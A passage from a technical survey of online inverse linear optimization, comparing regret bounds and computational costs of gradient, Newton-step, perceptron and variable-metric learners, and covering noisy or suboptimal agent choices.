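η(1 − ηB) Σ e_t ≤ C d ln T.

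With η = 1/(5B), the factor on the left is 4/(25B), so the total error is at most (25/4) B C d ln T. The squares can cancel at most a fifth of the sum of errors here. In general online learning, e_t can be negative in some rounds, so the sum of errors can be small even when the sum of squares is large.

The update uses a d × d matrix A_t, which starts as a multiple of the identity matrix. With g_t = x̂_t − x_t, each mistake changes it by

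A_t = A_{t−1} + η² g_t g_tᵀ.

For any direction u, the number uᵀA_t u is therefore a starting constant plus η² times the sum of (u·g_s)² over past rounds. It is large if past recommendations and choices have often differed along u. The learner moves from w_t in the direction −A_t⁻¹g_t, which makes its steps shorter along directions where past recommendations and choices have differed more. If this step ends outside the candidate set W, the learner moves to the nearest point of W, with distance measured by A_t.

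The matrix has d² entries regardless of the number of rounds, and updating it after a mistake takes on the order of d² operations. Projecting back onto W takes on the order of d³ operations if W is a ball. The logarithm in the bound comes from the determinant of A_T, which is the product of d eigenvalues that each grow at most in proportion to T. Kitaoka's result that the number of mistakes on whole-number menus is finite applies to this same method.

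### A version without projection

The return to W is the slowest part of the Newton step, and it turns out to be unnecessary. Multiplying an estimate by a positive number changes no recommendation, so nothing is lost if the estimate leaves the ball. Sakaue (2026), in *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness*, uses this fact to adapt the second-order perceptron, a method for classification. The learner keeps the running sum ζ_t of the differences g_t and the matrix A_t = λI + Σ g_s g_sᵀ, and its next estimate is

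w_{t+1} = −A_t⁻¹ ζ_t.

The regret is −w*·ζ_T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square is at most the product of w*ᵀA_T w* and ζ_Tᵀ A_T⁻¹ ζ_T. Because each recommendation is best under the current estimate, w_t·g_t is never negative, which keeps the second factor below H = ln det(A_T/λ), a quantity of order d ln T. The first factor is λ‖w*‖² plus the sum of the squared shortfalls. If no shortfall exceeds B, that sum is at most B times the regret R, so

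R² ≤ (λ‖w*‖² + BR) H, and therefore R ≤ BH + ‖w*‖√(λH).

The argument again depends on the shortfalls being bounded and never negative. It gives a bound on the regret but not on the total error, because the method does not control the length of its estimates.

On the running example with λ = 1, the first estimate is zero, so both options tie. If the learner recommends (1, 0), its next estimate is (−1/3, 1/3). When the three menus repeat in order, the learner makes its last mistake in round 9, after losing 0.64 in total. The gradient learner with a step size of 0.5 lost 0.60 on the same menus, so the matrix doesn't help with only two features and a handful of rounds.

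Sakaue found that the perceptron ran faster and had smaller regret than the Newton step on a larger problem, in which the agent picks five items out of ten and its tastes depend on ten circumstances. The perceptron also extends to kernel methods, which allow tastes to depend on circumstances in very flexible ways. With kernels, the computation in round t grows with t², compared with about t³ for a method that has to project. The perceptron update also works when the agent sometimes chooses badly, a case in which the Newton approach needs MetaGrad, which runs many copies with different values of η.

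### When the extra computation pays

The order of growth is a poor guide for short runs. With ten features and 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and d ln T is 92, but with a hundred features d ln T is 921. The constants also matter. The last two columns below come from the bounds in the proofs, with ten features, w* and all options in the unit ball, and λ = d for the perceptron.

| Method | Growth of regret | Work per round besides the oracle | Bound, T = 10,000 | Bound, T = 1,000,000 |
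|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | √T | d, plus a simple projection | 400 | 4,000 |
| Centroid rule | d ln T | about d⁵T³ | 4,760 | 6,508 |
| Online Newton step | d ln T | d², plus a projection of order d³ | 1,016 | 2,155 |
| Second-order perceptron | d ln T | d² | 144 | 245 |

These worst-case guarantees don't predict actual performance, but they suggest that the centroid rule is mainly of theoretical interest. The Newton step's projection is worth the extra computation when the designer needs a bound on the total error, for instance because the estimate itself has to explain the agent's choices. If the designer only needs recommendations, the perceptron takes less computation and has a smaller worst-case bound. Unlike the circumcentre and centroid methods, the Newton step and the perceptron don't require the designer to know T in advance.

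Gradient steps are still the practical choice when there are very many features. With 100,000 features, the matrix would have ten billion entries and take up about 80 gigabytes. With a few hundred, the matrix adds very little computation compared with an oracle that solves an integer program every round, so the designer may as well use it.

Newer methods have regret bounds that do not grow with T, which helps in very long runs. The method in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* also needs only about d² operations per round. With ten features, though, the perceptron's bound is lower than that method's for roughly the first 180,000 rounds. The plain circumcentre rule is for when the record of choices is complete and someone has to make a single new decision with the smallest possible worst-case shortfall.

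## Methods whose total regret stays bounded

A horizon-free bound caps the total regret even if the rounds go on forever. If the cap is 90, the hospital resident's recommendations fall short by 0.1 or more for at most 900 patients.

These losses can occur at any time under the bound. The learner may see easy menus for a million rounds and then face menus that require it to compare two features for the first time. The bound also does not limit the number of wrong recommendations, because mistakes can continue forever if their shortfalls shrink quickly enough.

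In 2021, Gollapudi and colleagues found a regret bound that does not depend on the number of rounds but is exponential in the number of features, d. Between August and October 2026, four papers lowered the bound for arbitrary menus to about 13√d. Below, w* and all options lie in the unit ball unless otherwise stated.

### No learner can guarantee less than √d

Sakaue gives a short proof of the lower bound, adapted from *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*. A coin flip decides whether each entry of w* is 1/√d or −1/√d, so w* has length 1. In round i, for i from 1 to d, the menu contains only e_i and −e_i, where e_i has a 1 for feature i and zeros elsewhere. The agent takes the option whose sign matches entry i of w*, which has utility 1/√d.

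Before round i, the agent's choices have revealed only the signs for features 1 to i − 1, so any learner has an even chance of making the wrong recommendation. A wrong recommendation has utility −1/√d, which is 2/√d less than the best option. The expected regret is therefore 1/√d per round, or √d over d rounds.

This is an average over all possible signs, so for at least one fixed w* the learner's expected total regret is at least √d. Later rounds cannot reduce the total because no shortfall is negative. If the number of rounds T is smaller than the number of features d, the adversary can put all the weight on T features, and the same argument gives √T. No method can therefore avoid regret that grows like √T in the first d rounds, and gradient steps are within a constant factor of the best possible regret over those rounds.

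Telling the learner its shortfall after each round would not help, since the agent's choice already reveals the sign. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* shows that the value of the cutting-plane game is exactly √d if the learner sees its losses. The loss is r_t = (w* − p_t)·v_t, where p_t is the learner's point and v_t the adversary's reply, so seeing r_t reveals the exact value of w*·v_t. The learner picks the shortest vector that agrees with all the values so far. It can then incur a loss only when v_t points partly outside the span of earlier replies, which happens at most d times. The squares of these losses sum to at most 1, so the losses sum to at most √d.

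*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* proves that the regret can be at least Bd/4, where B is the largest value of (w − w′)·(x − x′) for any two candidate vectors and any two options on a menu. This bound is proportional to d because the paper fixes the size of a single loss instead of the length of the options. The entries of w* are again ±1/√d, but each menu is a line segment along one axis, from −(B/4)√d to (B/4)√d. Mistaking one end for the other adds B/2 to the regret for any d, because the options get longer as d grows. Fitting the options into the unit ball requires reducing B to 4/√d, which makes the bound √d.

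Dewasurendra proves a lower bound of d/2 for vectors w* with entries of ±1. These vectors have length √d, so dividing the bound by their length gives √d/2. The linear bound is also compatible with the gradient method's √T guarantee, because the options in that construction are so long that the guarantee, LK₂√T, is at least Bd once T reaches d.

### A weighted vote

In August 2026, Dewasurendra obtained the first regret bound for arbitrary menus that is polynomial in the dimension d and does not depend on the number of rounds. The learner combines the predictions of many candidate vectors at many levels of accuracy.

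Suppose utilities are scaled so that no shortfall exceeds 1. For each accuracy 2^(−j), with j = 1, 2, 3, …, the learner lays a grid over the candidate weight vectors, fine enough that one of the grid vectors gives every possible shortfall to within 2^(−j−1). Each grid vector defines a test that accepts an option if, under that vector, the option is within 2^(−j−1) of the best on the menu. The tests at accuracy 2^(−j) split a total starting weight of 2^(−j), so the starting weights of all the tests add up to 1. Each round has three steps.

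1. The learner recommends the option whose accepting tests have the largest total weight.
2. It sees the agent's choice and deletes every test that rejects it.
3. It doubles the weight of every test that accepts the agent's choice but rejects the recommendation.

The learner doubles the weight of the tests that accept only the agent's choice and deletes the tests that accept only the recommendation. Since the recommendation won the vote, the deletion removes at least as much weight as the doubling adds, so the total weight never increases.

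At every accuracy, the grid vector that measures shortfalls almost correctly always accepts the agent's choice, so it is never eliminated. It also rejects any recommendation with a shortfall above 2^(−j), and each such rejection doubles its weight. The weight cannot exceed 1, so there are at most log₂ N_j + j such rounds, where N_j is the number of tests at that accuracy. This limit grows roughly like d × j, while the corresponding shortfalls shrink like 2^(−j), so the sum of their products over all j is finite and of order d. In the unit ball, the regret is at most about 2(4.6d + 3), or 465 with 50 features.

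A single grid would give only d ln T, because errors too small for the grid to detect could recur in every round. Dewasurendra tested the difference with two features and an adversary that looked for the learner's worst current mistake. Over 512 rounds, the vote used 6,427 tests and lost 2.07 on average, while a learner with a single tolerance of 1/4 lost 88.92 and one with a tolerance of 1/32 lost 21.32. Each learner faced its own adversary, so they did not all see the same menus.

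The vote is impossible to run with many features, because for 50 features and a million rounds the finest grid alone has more than 10³⁰⁰ vectors. The method is also improper, meaning that the option that wins the vote may not be the best under any single weight vector.

### A matrix update with a finite budget

The September 2026 paper *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* gave the first proper method with a regret bound of order d. The method is a strategy for the cutting-plane game.

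Like the online Newton step, the method keeps a matrix H_t that records which directions the learner has explored. The matrix starts as the identity and the estimate p_1 as zero. After each reply v_t, the learner computes

s_t = √(v_tᵀ H_t⁻¹ v_t),

H_{t+1} = H_t + (τ/s_t) v_t v_tᵀ,

p_{t+1} = p_t + α H_{t+1}⁻¹ v_t.

s_t is 1 in a completely unexplored direction and small in a well-explored one. The new step is dividing by s_t, which makes the matrix grow faster along directions the learner has already explored, so repeated steps along them shrink quickly.

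The proof follows the squared distance from the estimate to w*, measured with the current matrix:

D_t² = (p_t − w*)ᵀ H_t (p_t − w*).

Substituting the new estimate and expanding the square gives

D_{t+1}² = D_t² + (τ/s_t) r_t² − 2α r_t + α² v_tᵀ H_{t+1}⁻¹ v_t.

The second term is a penalty, because adding to the matrix makes the existing gap count for more. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, r_t is at most D_t s_t, so the penalty is at most τ D_t r_t. If τ D_t ≤ α, it cancels at most half of the progress 2α r_t. The last term is at most α² s_t², since H_{t+1} is at least as large as H_t in every direction. Hence

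D_{t+1}² ≤ D_t² − α r_t + α² s_t².

Adding this up over all rounds gives

α Σ r_t ≤ D_1² − D_{T+1}² + α² Σ s_t².

The regret is therefore finite if the sum of s_t² is finite. Earlier proofs for methods of this kind used the logarithm of the determinant of H_t, which can grow like d ln T. The new proof uses the trace of H_t^(−1/2), which is the sum of 1/√λ over the eigenvalues λ of H_t. This trace starts at d and can only fall towards zero.

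To see how far it falls in one round, first write the change in the inverse matrix, using the Sherman–Morrison formula:

H_t⁻¹ − H_{t+1}⁻¹ = [τ/(s_t + τ s_t²)] H_t⁻¹ v_t v_tᵀ H_t⁻¹.

The square root is concave, so its graph lies below its tangents. Klein's inequality extends this fact to traces of matrices and gives

tr(H_t^(−1/2)) − tr(H_{t+1}^(−1/2)) ≥ ½ tr[(H_t⁻¹ − H_{t+1}⁻¹) H_t^(1/2)] = τ v_tᵀ H_t^(−3/2) v_t / (2s_t + 2τ s_t²).

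Because v_t has length 1 and the function x^(3/2) is convex, v_tᵀ H_t^(−3/2) v_t is at least s_t³. The drop is therefore at least τ s_t²/(2 + 2τ s_t), which is at least τ s_t²/4 when τ ≤ 1. All the drops together cannot exceed d, so

Σ s_t² ≤ 4d/τ.

The paper sets τ = 1/(6d) and α = 1/(2√3 d), so the sum of s_t² is at most 24d². If D_t² has been at most 3 so far, then τ D_t ≤ α and the distance inequality applies. It gives D_{t+1}² ≤ 1 + 24d²α² = 3, so the condition continues to hold. Putting the same numbers into the sum gives α Σ r_t ≤ 3, and therefore

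Σ r_t ≤ 6√3 d.

The regret in the choice problem is at most twice this, or about 20.8d.

With one feature, the matrix is a single number h, and s_t² = 1/h. If each update adds τ to h, then h grows in proportion to t, and the sum of s_t² grows like ln T. If each update adds τ/s_t = τ√h, then √h grows in proportion to t, so s_t² falls like 1/t² and its sum is finite.

If all the options lie in a common k-dimensional flat space, the bound can also depend on k instead of the number of features, d. A version of the algorithm that restarts whenever it encounters enough new directions has regret of at most 84k and does not need k as an input. This improves on the 20.8d bound when k is less than about a quarter of d.

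### A √d bound from polynomials

Later in September, Sakaue reduced the dependence on d to √d. The learner again combines comparisons at many levels of accuracy, but replaces the grids with matrices that act on polynomials in the weights. For any two options x and y, it builds a matrix B at each level from the options alone. Each level also has a map φ that turns w* into a long vector of polynomial terms, φ(w*), which the learner never observes. At every level, φ(w*)ᵀ B φ(w*) is positive exactly when the agent prefers y to x.

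The learner keeps a score matrix at each level and uses these matrices to compare every pair of options on the menu. It then solves a linear program to find a randomized recommendation that no option beats on average under the current scores. After seeing the agent's choice, it updates the matrices.

Level k of the proof contributes the logarithm of the number of polynomial terms, divided by 2^k. The degree of the polynomials grows like 4^k. The logarithm is small at coarse levels, where the degree is much smaller than d, and at fine levels it grows more slowly than 2^k. The largest contributions, of order √d, therefore come from levels where 2^k is close to √d, and all the contributions sum to at most 36√d. In Dewasurendra's vote, even the coarsest grid contributes a term of order d.

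The method settles how regret must grow with d, but it is not practical. With 50 features, the largest score matrix in the first round has about 4 × 10²³ rows. The expected regret is at most 2²¹√d, or about 14.8 million. Over a million rounds this bound is useless, because a learner can lose at most 2 per round, or 2 million in total. Sakaue did not try to make the constant small. The method is also improper. Sakaue asked whether an algorithm with polynomial running time could achieve the same rate.

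### Revoking old updates

In October, Gupta and colleagues answered this question with a proper, deterministic, polynomial-time method. They started from the September variable-metric method, whose extra factor of √d comes from its short steps.

In the cutting-plane game, suppose w* = e_1 and every reply is also e_1. The estimate moves by at most α = 1/(2√3 d) per round, so it needs at least about 1.7d rounds to cover half the distance to w*. The learner incurs regret of at least 1/2 in each of those rounds, so the total regret is at least about 0.87d.

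Steps of order 1/√d would cover the distance soon enough. But the proof's total allowance for the steps is 4dα²/τ, and with α of order 1/√d, this stays constant only if τ is constant too. The learner would then have to add much more to the matrix after each reply. If these additions were permanent, they could stop the learner altogether.

Gupta and colleagues use the weight 1/(8s_t²). In the same example, permanent updates of this size would make each step 8/9 as long as the one before. With α = 1/(3√d), all the steps together would cover at most 9α = 3/√d. For 50 features this is 0.42, so the estimate would never reach w* and would lose more than 0.57 in every round. (An agent's choices could not produce this particular run, because one step along e_1 is enough to rank options along that axis correctly. The bound for the game has to cover it anyway.)

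The solution is to remove an update from the matrix once the estimate has moved far enough to leave that update's slab, the region between two parallel flat boundaries.

1. The learner names p_t and receives v_t.
2. It moves the estimate in the direction H⁻¹v_t for a time α. Whenever the estimate reaches the edge of an active update's slab, the learner removes that update from H and continues in the new direction H⁻¹v_t.
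3. It computes s_t² = v_tᵀ H⁻¹ v_t with the updates that remain, and adds v_t v_tᵀ/(8s_t²) to H.
4. It gives this update a slab that contains all points within 4α s_t² of the new estimate, measured along v_t.

The slabs only determine how long the learner remains cautious about moving in a direction it has recently explored, and they contain no information about where w* is.

The proof again tracks the squared distance to w*. Write γ_t = 1/(8s_t²) for the weight of the update and a for (w* − p_{t+1})·v_t, the remaining gap along v_t when the learner adds it. Adding the update increases the squared distance by γ_t a². If the estimate has moved by Δ along v_t when the learner revokes the update, the squared distance falls by γ_t(a − Δ)². The net charge is

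γ_t a² − γ_t(a − Δ)² = γ_t(2aΔ − Δ²).

The refund has cancelled the a² term, which was too large for the steps to absorb. To bound the rest, let ξ be the distance that the estimate moved along v_t in round t itself, so that a = r_t − ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and α s_t². The net charge becomes

2γ_t Δ r_t − γ_t Δ(Δ + 2ξ).

At the edge of the slab, Δ is either 4α s_t² or −4α s_t², so the first term is at most α r_t and the second is at most −α² s_t². The move in round t changed the squared distance by at most −2α r_t + α² s_t². When we add the two terms to this change, the α² s_t² terms cancel, and the squared distance falls by at least α r_t overall.

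This calculation requires the learner to remove the update exactly at the edge, because the amount recovered might not offset the loss from the move if the learner removed it earlier, and 2γ_t Δ r_t could exceed α r_t if it did so later.

Updates that the learner never revokes leave a cost of at most (9/8)α² s_t² each. To bound their sum, the proof builds a second matrix from these surviving updates alone and follows the trace of its inverse. This starts at d and falls by at least s_t²/9 with each surviving update, so their s_t² add up to at most 9d. The initial squared distance is at most 1, and therefore

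α Σ r_t ≤ 1 + (9/8)α² × 9d = 17/8.

With α = 1/(3√d), the regret is at most (51/8)√d in the game and (51/4)√d in the choice problem. AI systems found the main proofs of both variable-metric papers. Cogentic, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so for the September method, and Colosseum, built on Gemini 4, did so for the October method.

### Menus with extra structure

Other researchers obtained finite bounds by restricting the menus. Sakaue and colleagues proved a regret bound of order 1/Δ² under the gap condition that also controls prediction loss, where Δ is the gap per unit of distance. The three menus of the running example satisfy this condition only if Δ is at most 0.051, because the options in round 2 are close in value, so 1/Δ² is at least about 380. A horizon-free guarantee matters most in long runs, but if the menus vary, some options will probably be even closer in value, which would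 weaken the bound further.

*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* studies M-convex menus, which are sets of whole-number vectors with an exchange property. Suppose x and y are any two options on the menu, and x has more of some feature i than y does. Then y has more of some feature j than x does, and moving one unit from i to j in x, and one from j to i in y, gives two options that are also on the menu. Examples include all ways to pick five songs out of ten, and all ways to connect the points of a network without forming a loop.

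On such a menu, an option is best exactly when no swap of a single unit improves it, so we can compare individual weights from each choice. If the agent picks songs 1 to 5 out of ten, every picked song has at least as much weight as every song left out, which gives 25 comparisons.

A simple learner keeps a list of these comparisons and uses any weights that satisfy them all. If the true weights are all different, every mistake adds at least one new comparison. Since d features form d(d − 1)/2 pairs, the learner makes at most 45 mistakes with ten features and 1,225 with 50. A more elaborate version uses the centroid of all weight vectors that fit the comparisons. Each mistake then removes a fixed share of the volume, while the vectors that rank the features as the agent does always occupy at least 1/d! of the original cube. The number of mistakes is therefore of order d ln d, or at most 323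 with 50 features. If the regret from each mistake is at most a constant, the total regret has the same order.

Kitaoka's finite bounds for whole-number menus do not need the exchange property, but they do require the features to have a limited range. The analysis also requires that some weight vector make the agent's choice better than every other corner of the menu by at least a margin γ, on every menu that could appear. This vector does not have to be w*. If w* is (0.5001, 0.4999), for example, the agent prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1) by only 0.0002, but the weight vector (1, 0) gives the same choice with a margin of 1.

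For whole-number menus, Kitaoka proves a lower limit on γ that depends only on the number of features and their ranges. With ten yes-or-no features and non-negative weights that sum to 1, this limit is about 7 × 10⁻⁹. At that value, Kitaoka's bound for gradient steps, which is proportional to 1/γ, is about 5.8 billion. The bound for the online Newton step is about 1,900 because it depends on γ only through its logarithm.

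Gupta and colleagues' method has regret of at most 64 on the same problem. Kitaoka's limit on the Newton step's mistakes is about 275 billion here, so it matters mainly in theory. On M-convex menus the margin is much larger, at least 2/(d(d − 1)), because evenly spaced weights in the agent's order explain every choice. When the agent picks five items out of ten, the Newton step therefore makes at most about 24,600 mistakes. The list of comparisons makes at most 45, but the Newton step doesn't require the designer to know that the menus are M-convex.

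### Comparing the guarantees and their cost

The table compares the bounds for arbitrary menus in the unit ball, with 50 features and a million rounds. The gradient learner uses the shrinking step. The perceptron's bound comes from the formula in the previous section.

| Method | Proper | Work per round besides the oracle | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | Yes | d, plus a simple projection | 6,000 |
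| Second-order perceptron | Yes | d² | 874 |
| Weighted vote | No | Exponential in d | 465 |
| Variable metric | Yes | d² | 1,039 |
| Matrices on polynomials | No | Exponential in d | 14.8 million (expected) |
| Variable metric with revocation | Yes | d² + Td on average | 90 |
| Lower limit for any learner | – | – | 7 |

A horizon-free bound can be larger than one that grows with the number of rounds. The gradient bound is 6√T, which stays below 1,039 for the first 30,000 rounds. It stays below 90 for about 226 rounds, so in shorter runs gradient steps have a smaller bound than either variable-metric method. The crossover point depends on the tuning. If the gradient learner knows the horizon, its bound is 4√T, which stays below 90 for about 508 rounds. If it also starts from zero, its estimate begins at most 1 away from w*, so the bound falls to 2√T and stays below 90 for about 2,000 rounds.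 The September method's bound becomes smaller than the second-order perceptron's only after about 4.6 million rounds.

Gupta and colleagues report no experiments, so how much their method helps on real menus is unknown. For runs of more than a few thousand rounds, it has by far the smallest regret bound of any method a computer could run with 50 features. It needs extra computation because it keeps a list of active updates, which can grow by one with every mistake. A round then takes about d² + Td operations on average over T rounds, or tens of millions in this example.

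A variant skips an update when s_t² is at most 1/(t + 1)⁴, which changes the regret bound by less than 1%. With 50 features, it makes at most about 27,000 updates in a million rounds. Storing their directions takes about 11 megabytes, and the average work per round falls to the order of d² log T.

This still grows slowly with the length of the run. The September method needs d² operations per round however long it runs, but its regret guarantee is of order d. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether any learner can achieve regret of order √d with work per round that is polynomial in d and independent of T.

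## Learning from noisy or suboptimal choices

The guarantees so far assume that the learner sees the agent's best option in every round. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues distinguish two ways this assumption can fail. Under measurement noise, the agent chooses its best option but the learner observes it incorrectly, as when a shop's till records the wrong quantity. Under bounded rationality, the learner observes the choice correctly but the agent picks a worse option, perhaps because it was in a hurry.

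### The step that each problem breaks

The earlier guarantees rely on both parts of the total error, the shortfall and the suboptimality loss, being nonnegative. The shortfall is nonnegative if x_t is best under w*, and the suboptimality loss is nonnegative if x_t is on the menu.

A suboptimal choice can make the shortfall negative. Suppose that in round 1 of the running example, the agent with w* = (0.6, 0.8) mistakenly chooses (1, 0), worth 0.60, over (0, 1), worth 0.80. A learner with the estimate (0.5, 0.6) correctly recommends (0, 1). Its shortfall is −0.2, its suboptimality loss is 0.1 and its total error is −0.1. A gradient step would raise the first weight and lower the second, moving the estimate away from w*.

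A misread choice can also make the suboptimality loss negative, because the recorded option may not be on the menu. If the agent takes (1, 0) in round 3 and the learner records (1.1, 0.1), the recorded option is worth 0.74 under w*, more than any option on the menu. Even a learner that knew w* would have a suboptimality loss of −0.14.

Neither problem affects the convexity of the simple loss or the suboptimality loss, so gradient methods still keep their regret for these losses small. But the problems do change what that regret implies about the recommendations. In Appendix E of their paper, Chen and Kılınç-Karzan state that if the observed choices are on the menu but possibly suboptimal, the regret for the simple loss still bounds the regrets for the suboptimality loss and the shortfall. Their proof contains a sign error, and the corrected bound has an extra term, D_T, which is the total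 utility the agent loses through suboptimal choices.

Suppose the agent faces the round 1 menu in every round and makes the same mistake each time, while the learner keeps the estimate (1, 0). The recommendations match the choices, so the regret for the simple loss is zero. But a learner using w* would have recommended an option worth 0.2 more in every round, so the regret for the shortfall is 0.2T, which equals D_T. If the recorded choice may not be on the menu, low regret for the simple loss guarantees nothing about regret for the other two losses without some assumption about the noise.

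### Misread choices

Let y_t = x_t + ε_t be the recorded choice, where ε_t is the noise. The argument for gradient steps works for any sequence of vectors, so it still bounds the sum of (w_t − w*)·(x̂_t − y_t). The total error measured against the true choices is this sum plus

Σ (w_t − w*)·ε_t.

The same term appears in Chen and Kılınç-Karzan's bounds for noisy data. It can grow in proportion to T if the noise is biased, for example if the till always counts one carton of milk too many. If the noise averages zero in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, the term's expected value is zero because the learner fixes w_t before the noise occurs. With a suitable step size, the expected total error is then at most L√((K₂² + σ²)T), where L and K₂ are the diameters of the candidate set and the menus, and σ² is an upper bound on the average squared length of the noise. Unbiased noise therefore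 slows learning by a constant factor.

This conclusion holds only if the features are linear in the recorded quantities. If a feature is the square of a quantity, noise raises its average by the variance of the noise. These increases cancel when they are equal for all features and the weights sum to 1, but not if the till records some goods less accurately than others. Replacing an impossible record with the nearest option on the menu can also introduce bias.

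Chen and Kılınç-Karzan repeated some of their simulations with noisy records. They added an independent random error to each recorded quantity, drawn uniformly from [−δ/50, δ/50] for small noise and [−δ, δ] for large noise, where δ is the average length of the agent's choice vector. With 50 goods, the error vector's length is typically about 8% of δ for small noise and four times δ for large noise.

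| Agent's utility | Noise | Mirror descent, simple loss | Implicit update, simple loss | Implicit update, prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Small | Converges much as without noise | Converges much as without noise | Converges |
| Quadratic | Large | Converges more slowly | Converges more slowly | Seems not to converge |
| CES | Small | Converges much as without noise | Much less robust | Not tested |
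| CES | Large | Deteriorates | Deteriorates | Not tested |

With the quadratic utility and large noise, the predictions of both simple-loss methods still moved closer to the agent's true choices over time, and mirror descent showed this most clearly. This fits the argument above, since the simulated noise averages zero. The implicit update with the simple loss is a projected gradient step, so its weaker results with the CES utility must come from its step size or its use of squared distance, not from implicit updating itself.

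The bilevel method of Dong and colleagues seemed to fail under large noise, although it was the only one of the three with a published guarantee for noisy records. If the noise averages zero, then for any fixed estimate, the expected squared distance from the prediction to the record is the squared distance from the prediction to the true choice plus the variance of the noise. The variance is the same for every estimate, so noise does not change which estimate is best on average. However, the √T guarantee requires the prediction loss to be convex.

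A small regret for prediction loss would still leave some error in the predictions. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan's Appendix E implies that if every recorded choice is within ν of the true choice and the average regret goes to zero, the root-mean-square distance between predictions and true choices is at most 2ν in the long run.

Noise also makes the offline problem harder. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd showed in 2011 how to fit a convex problem's objective to noiseless data in polynomial time, whereas the NP-hardness result of Aswani and colleagues applies to noisy data. Gradient steps on the simple loss avoid this difficulty because the goal is good recommendations rather than the closest fit to the data.

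### Two kinds of regret when the agent chooses badly

From here on, the learner sees every choice correctly, but x_t may be any option on the menu. The agent's own loss in round t is ℓ_t(w*), the suboptimality loss of its true utility vector, and D_T is the sum of these losses. We can then compare the learner either with what the agent did or with what it should have done:

- regret against observed choices = Σ w*·(x_t − x̂_t);
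- regret against best choices = Σ [max over x in X_t of w*·x − w*·x̂_t].

Adding and subtracting w*·x_t in each round shows that the second sum equals the first plus D_T. The regret against observed choices can be negative because the learner may recommend better options than the agent takes, but the regret against best choices is never negative.

No learner can guarantee a small regret against best choices for every agent. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* points out that an agent that chooses the zero vector in every round reveals nothing about w*, so the regret against its best choices can grow in proportion to T. The theorems below therefore bound the regret against observed choices. If this regret is small and the agent's choices are nearly optimal, the learner's recommendations are nearly optimal too.

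### Bounds that depend on the agent's losses

Bärmann and colleagues extended their approach to suboptimal choices. For gradient steps, the argument needs no change, because it bounds the total error for any choices from the menu. The suboptimality loss is still non-negative, so the regret against the observed choices is at most LK₂√T however badly the agent chooses. The regret against the best choices is at most LK₂√T + D_T, where D_T is the agent's own total shortfall from those choices. If the agent is always within 0.01 of its best option, the learner's average shortfall is at most 0.01 in the limit as T grows.

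The online Newton step is more sensitive. Its logarithmic bound relies on the inequality e_t² ≤ B e_t, where e_t is the total error in round t and B limits its size. This fails when a bad choice makes e_t negative. The 2025 paper replaces it with

e_t² ≤ B e_t + 2B ℓ_t(w*).

If e_t is non-negative, this follows from the earlier inequality. If e_t is negative, then −e_t = w*·(x̂_t − x_t) − w_t·(x̂_t − x_t). Since w_t·(x̂_t − x_t) is non-negative, −e_t is at most w*·(x̂_t − x_t), which is at most ℓ_t(w*). Therefore e_t² ≤ B(−e_t) = B e_t + 2B(−e_t) ≤ B e_t + 2B ℓ_t(w*).

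Putting this into the earlier proof with the same setting, η = 1/(5B), adds D_T/2 to the bound on the total error. A smaller η would reduce this term but increase the term proportional to d ln T. The best η depends on D_T, which the learner doesn't know.

MetaGrad, a method by Tim van Erven and colleagues, avoids having to choose. It runs on the order of ln T copies of the Newton step, each with a different η, and averages their estimates, giving more weight to copies that have done well. Write E for the total error over all rounds and V for the sum of the e_t². MetaGrad guarantees that, for some constant C,

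E ≤ C(√(V d ln T) + B d ln T).

Summing the new inequality gives V ≤ BE + 2B D_T, and therefore

E ≤ C(√((E + 2D_T) B d ln T) + B d ln T).

E now appears on both sides, but the right-hand side grows only like √E, so E cannot be much larger than the remaining terms. This is called a self-bounding argument. With B constant, it limits the total error, and so the regret against observed choices, to order

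d ln T + √(D_T d ln T).

The square root in the MetaGrad bound matters when the agent keeps making small mistakes. If the agent loses a fixed amount in every round, D_T grows in proportion to T. The MetaGrad bound still guarantees that the average regret goes to zero, whereas a bound linear in D_T does not. The MetaGrad bound also applies to data collected in advance. If menus and choices are independent draws and no choice is more than s below the best, the expected suboptimality loss of the averaged estimate exceeds that of w* by at most order d ln T/T + √(s d ln T/T). MetaGrad needs about ln T times as many matrix updates and projections per round, but it still calls the oracle only once.

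In November 2026, Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, removed the horizon from the bound. When w* lies in the unit ball and the menus have bounded diameter, the regret against observed choices is at most of order

√d + d^(1/4) √D_T.

The method adapts the revocable updates of Gupta and colleagues. Each basic learner with a setting ε between 0 and 1 has regret at most of order √d/ε + εD_T. A small ε limits the damage from the agent's mistakes but slows learning. If D_T is larger than √d, the bound is smallest at ε = √(√d/D_T), where both terms equal d^(1/4)√D_T.

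Since D_T is unknown, the method starts a new learner with half the previous ε at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and combines their estimates. Sakaue arranges the learners in a binary tree, so that comparing the mixture with any one learner adds only a term of order √d/ε, the same order as that learner's own bound. Giving all the learners equal initial weight would usually add a term that grows with ln ln T. The combined method is still a proper learner, makes one oracle call per round, and requires neither D_T nor T as input.

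If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the bound improves to order ln(d + 1) + √(D_T ln(d + 1)), again for menus of bounded diameter. Ignoring constants, this is about 33 for 1,000 features and D_T = 100, compared with 88 for the unit ball.

### An agent that only has to match the recommendation

Some bounds hold for a suboptimal agent without any penalty. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* notes that its proof uses the agent's optimality only to establish w*·(x_t − x̂_t) ≥ 0. The agent therefore only needs to choose an option at least as good, by its own standard, as the one the learner recommended in that round. The bound of about 20.8d then applies to the regret against observed choices, however large D_T is. The same condition is enough for the bound of about 13√d proved by Gupta and colleagues.

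Suppose a menu has options worth 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 to the attending physician, who takes the one worth 0.6. The condition holds if the resident recommended the option worth 0.5, even though the attending's choice was 0.3 worse than the best option, but it fails if the resident recommended the option worth 0.9. The condition becomes harder to meet as the learner improves, because an agent that occasionally errs will more often do worse than a good recommendation. It is most plausible when the agent sees the recommendation first and departs from it only for something better.

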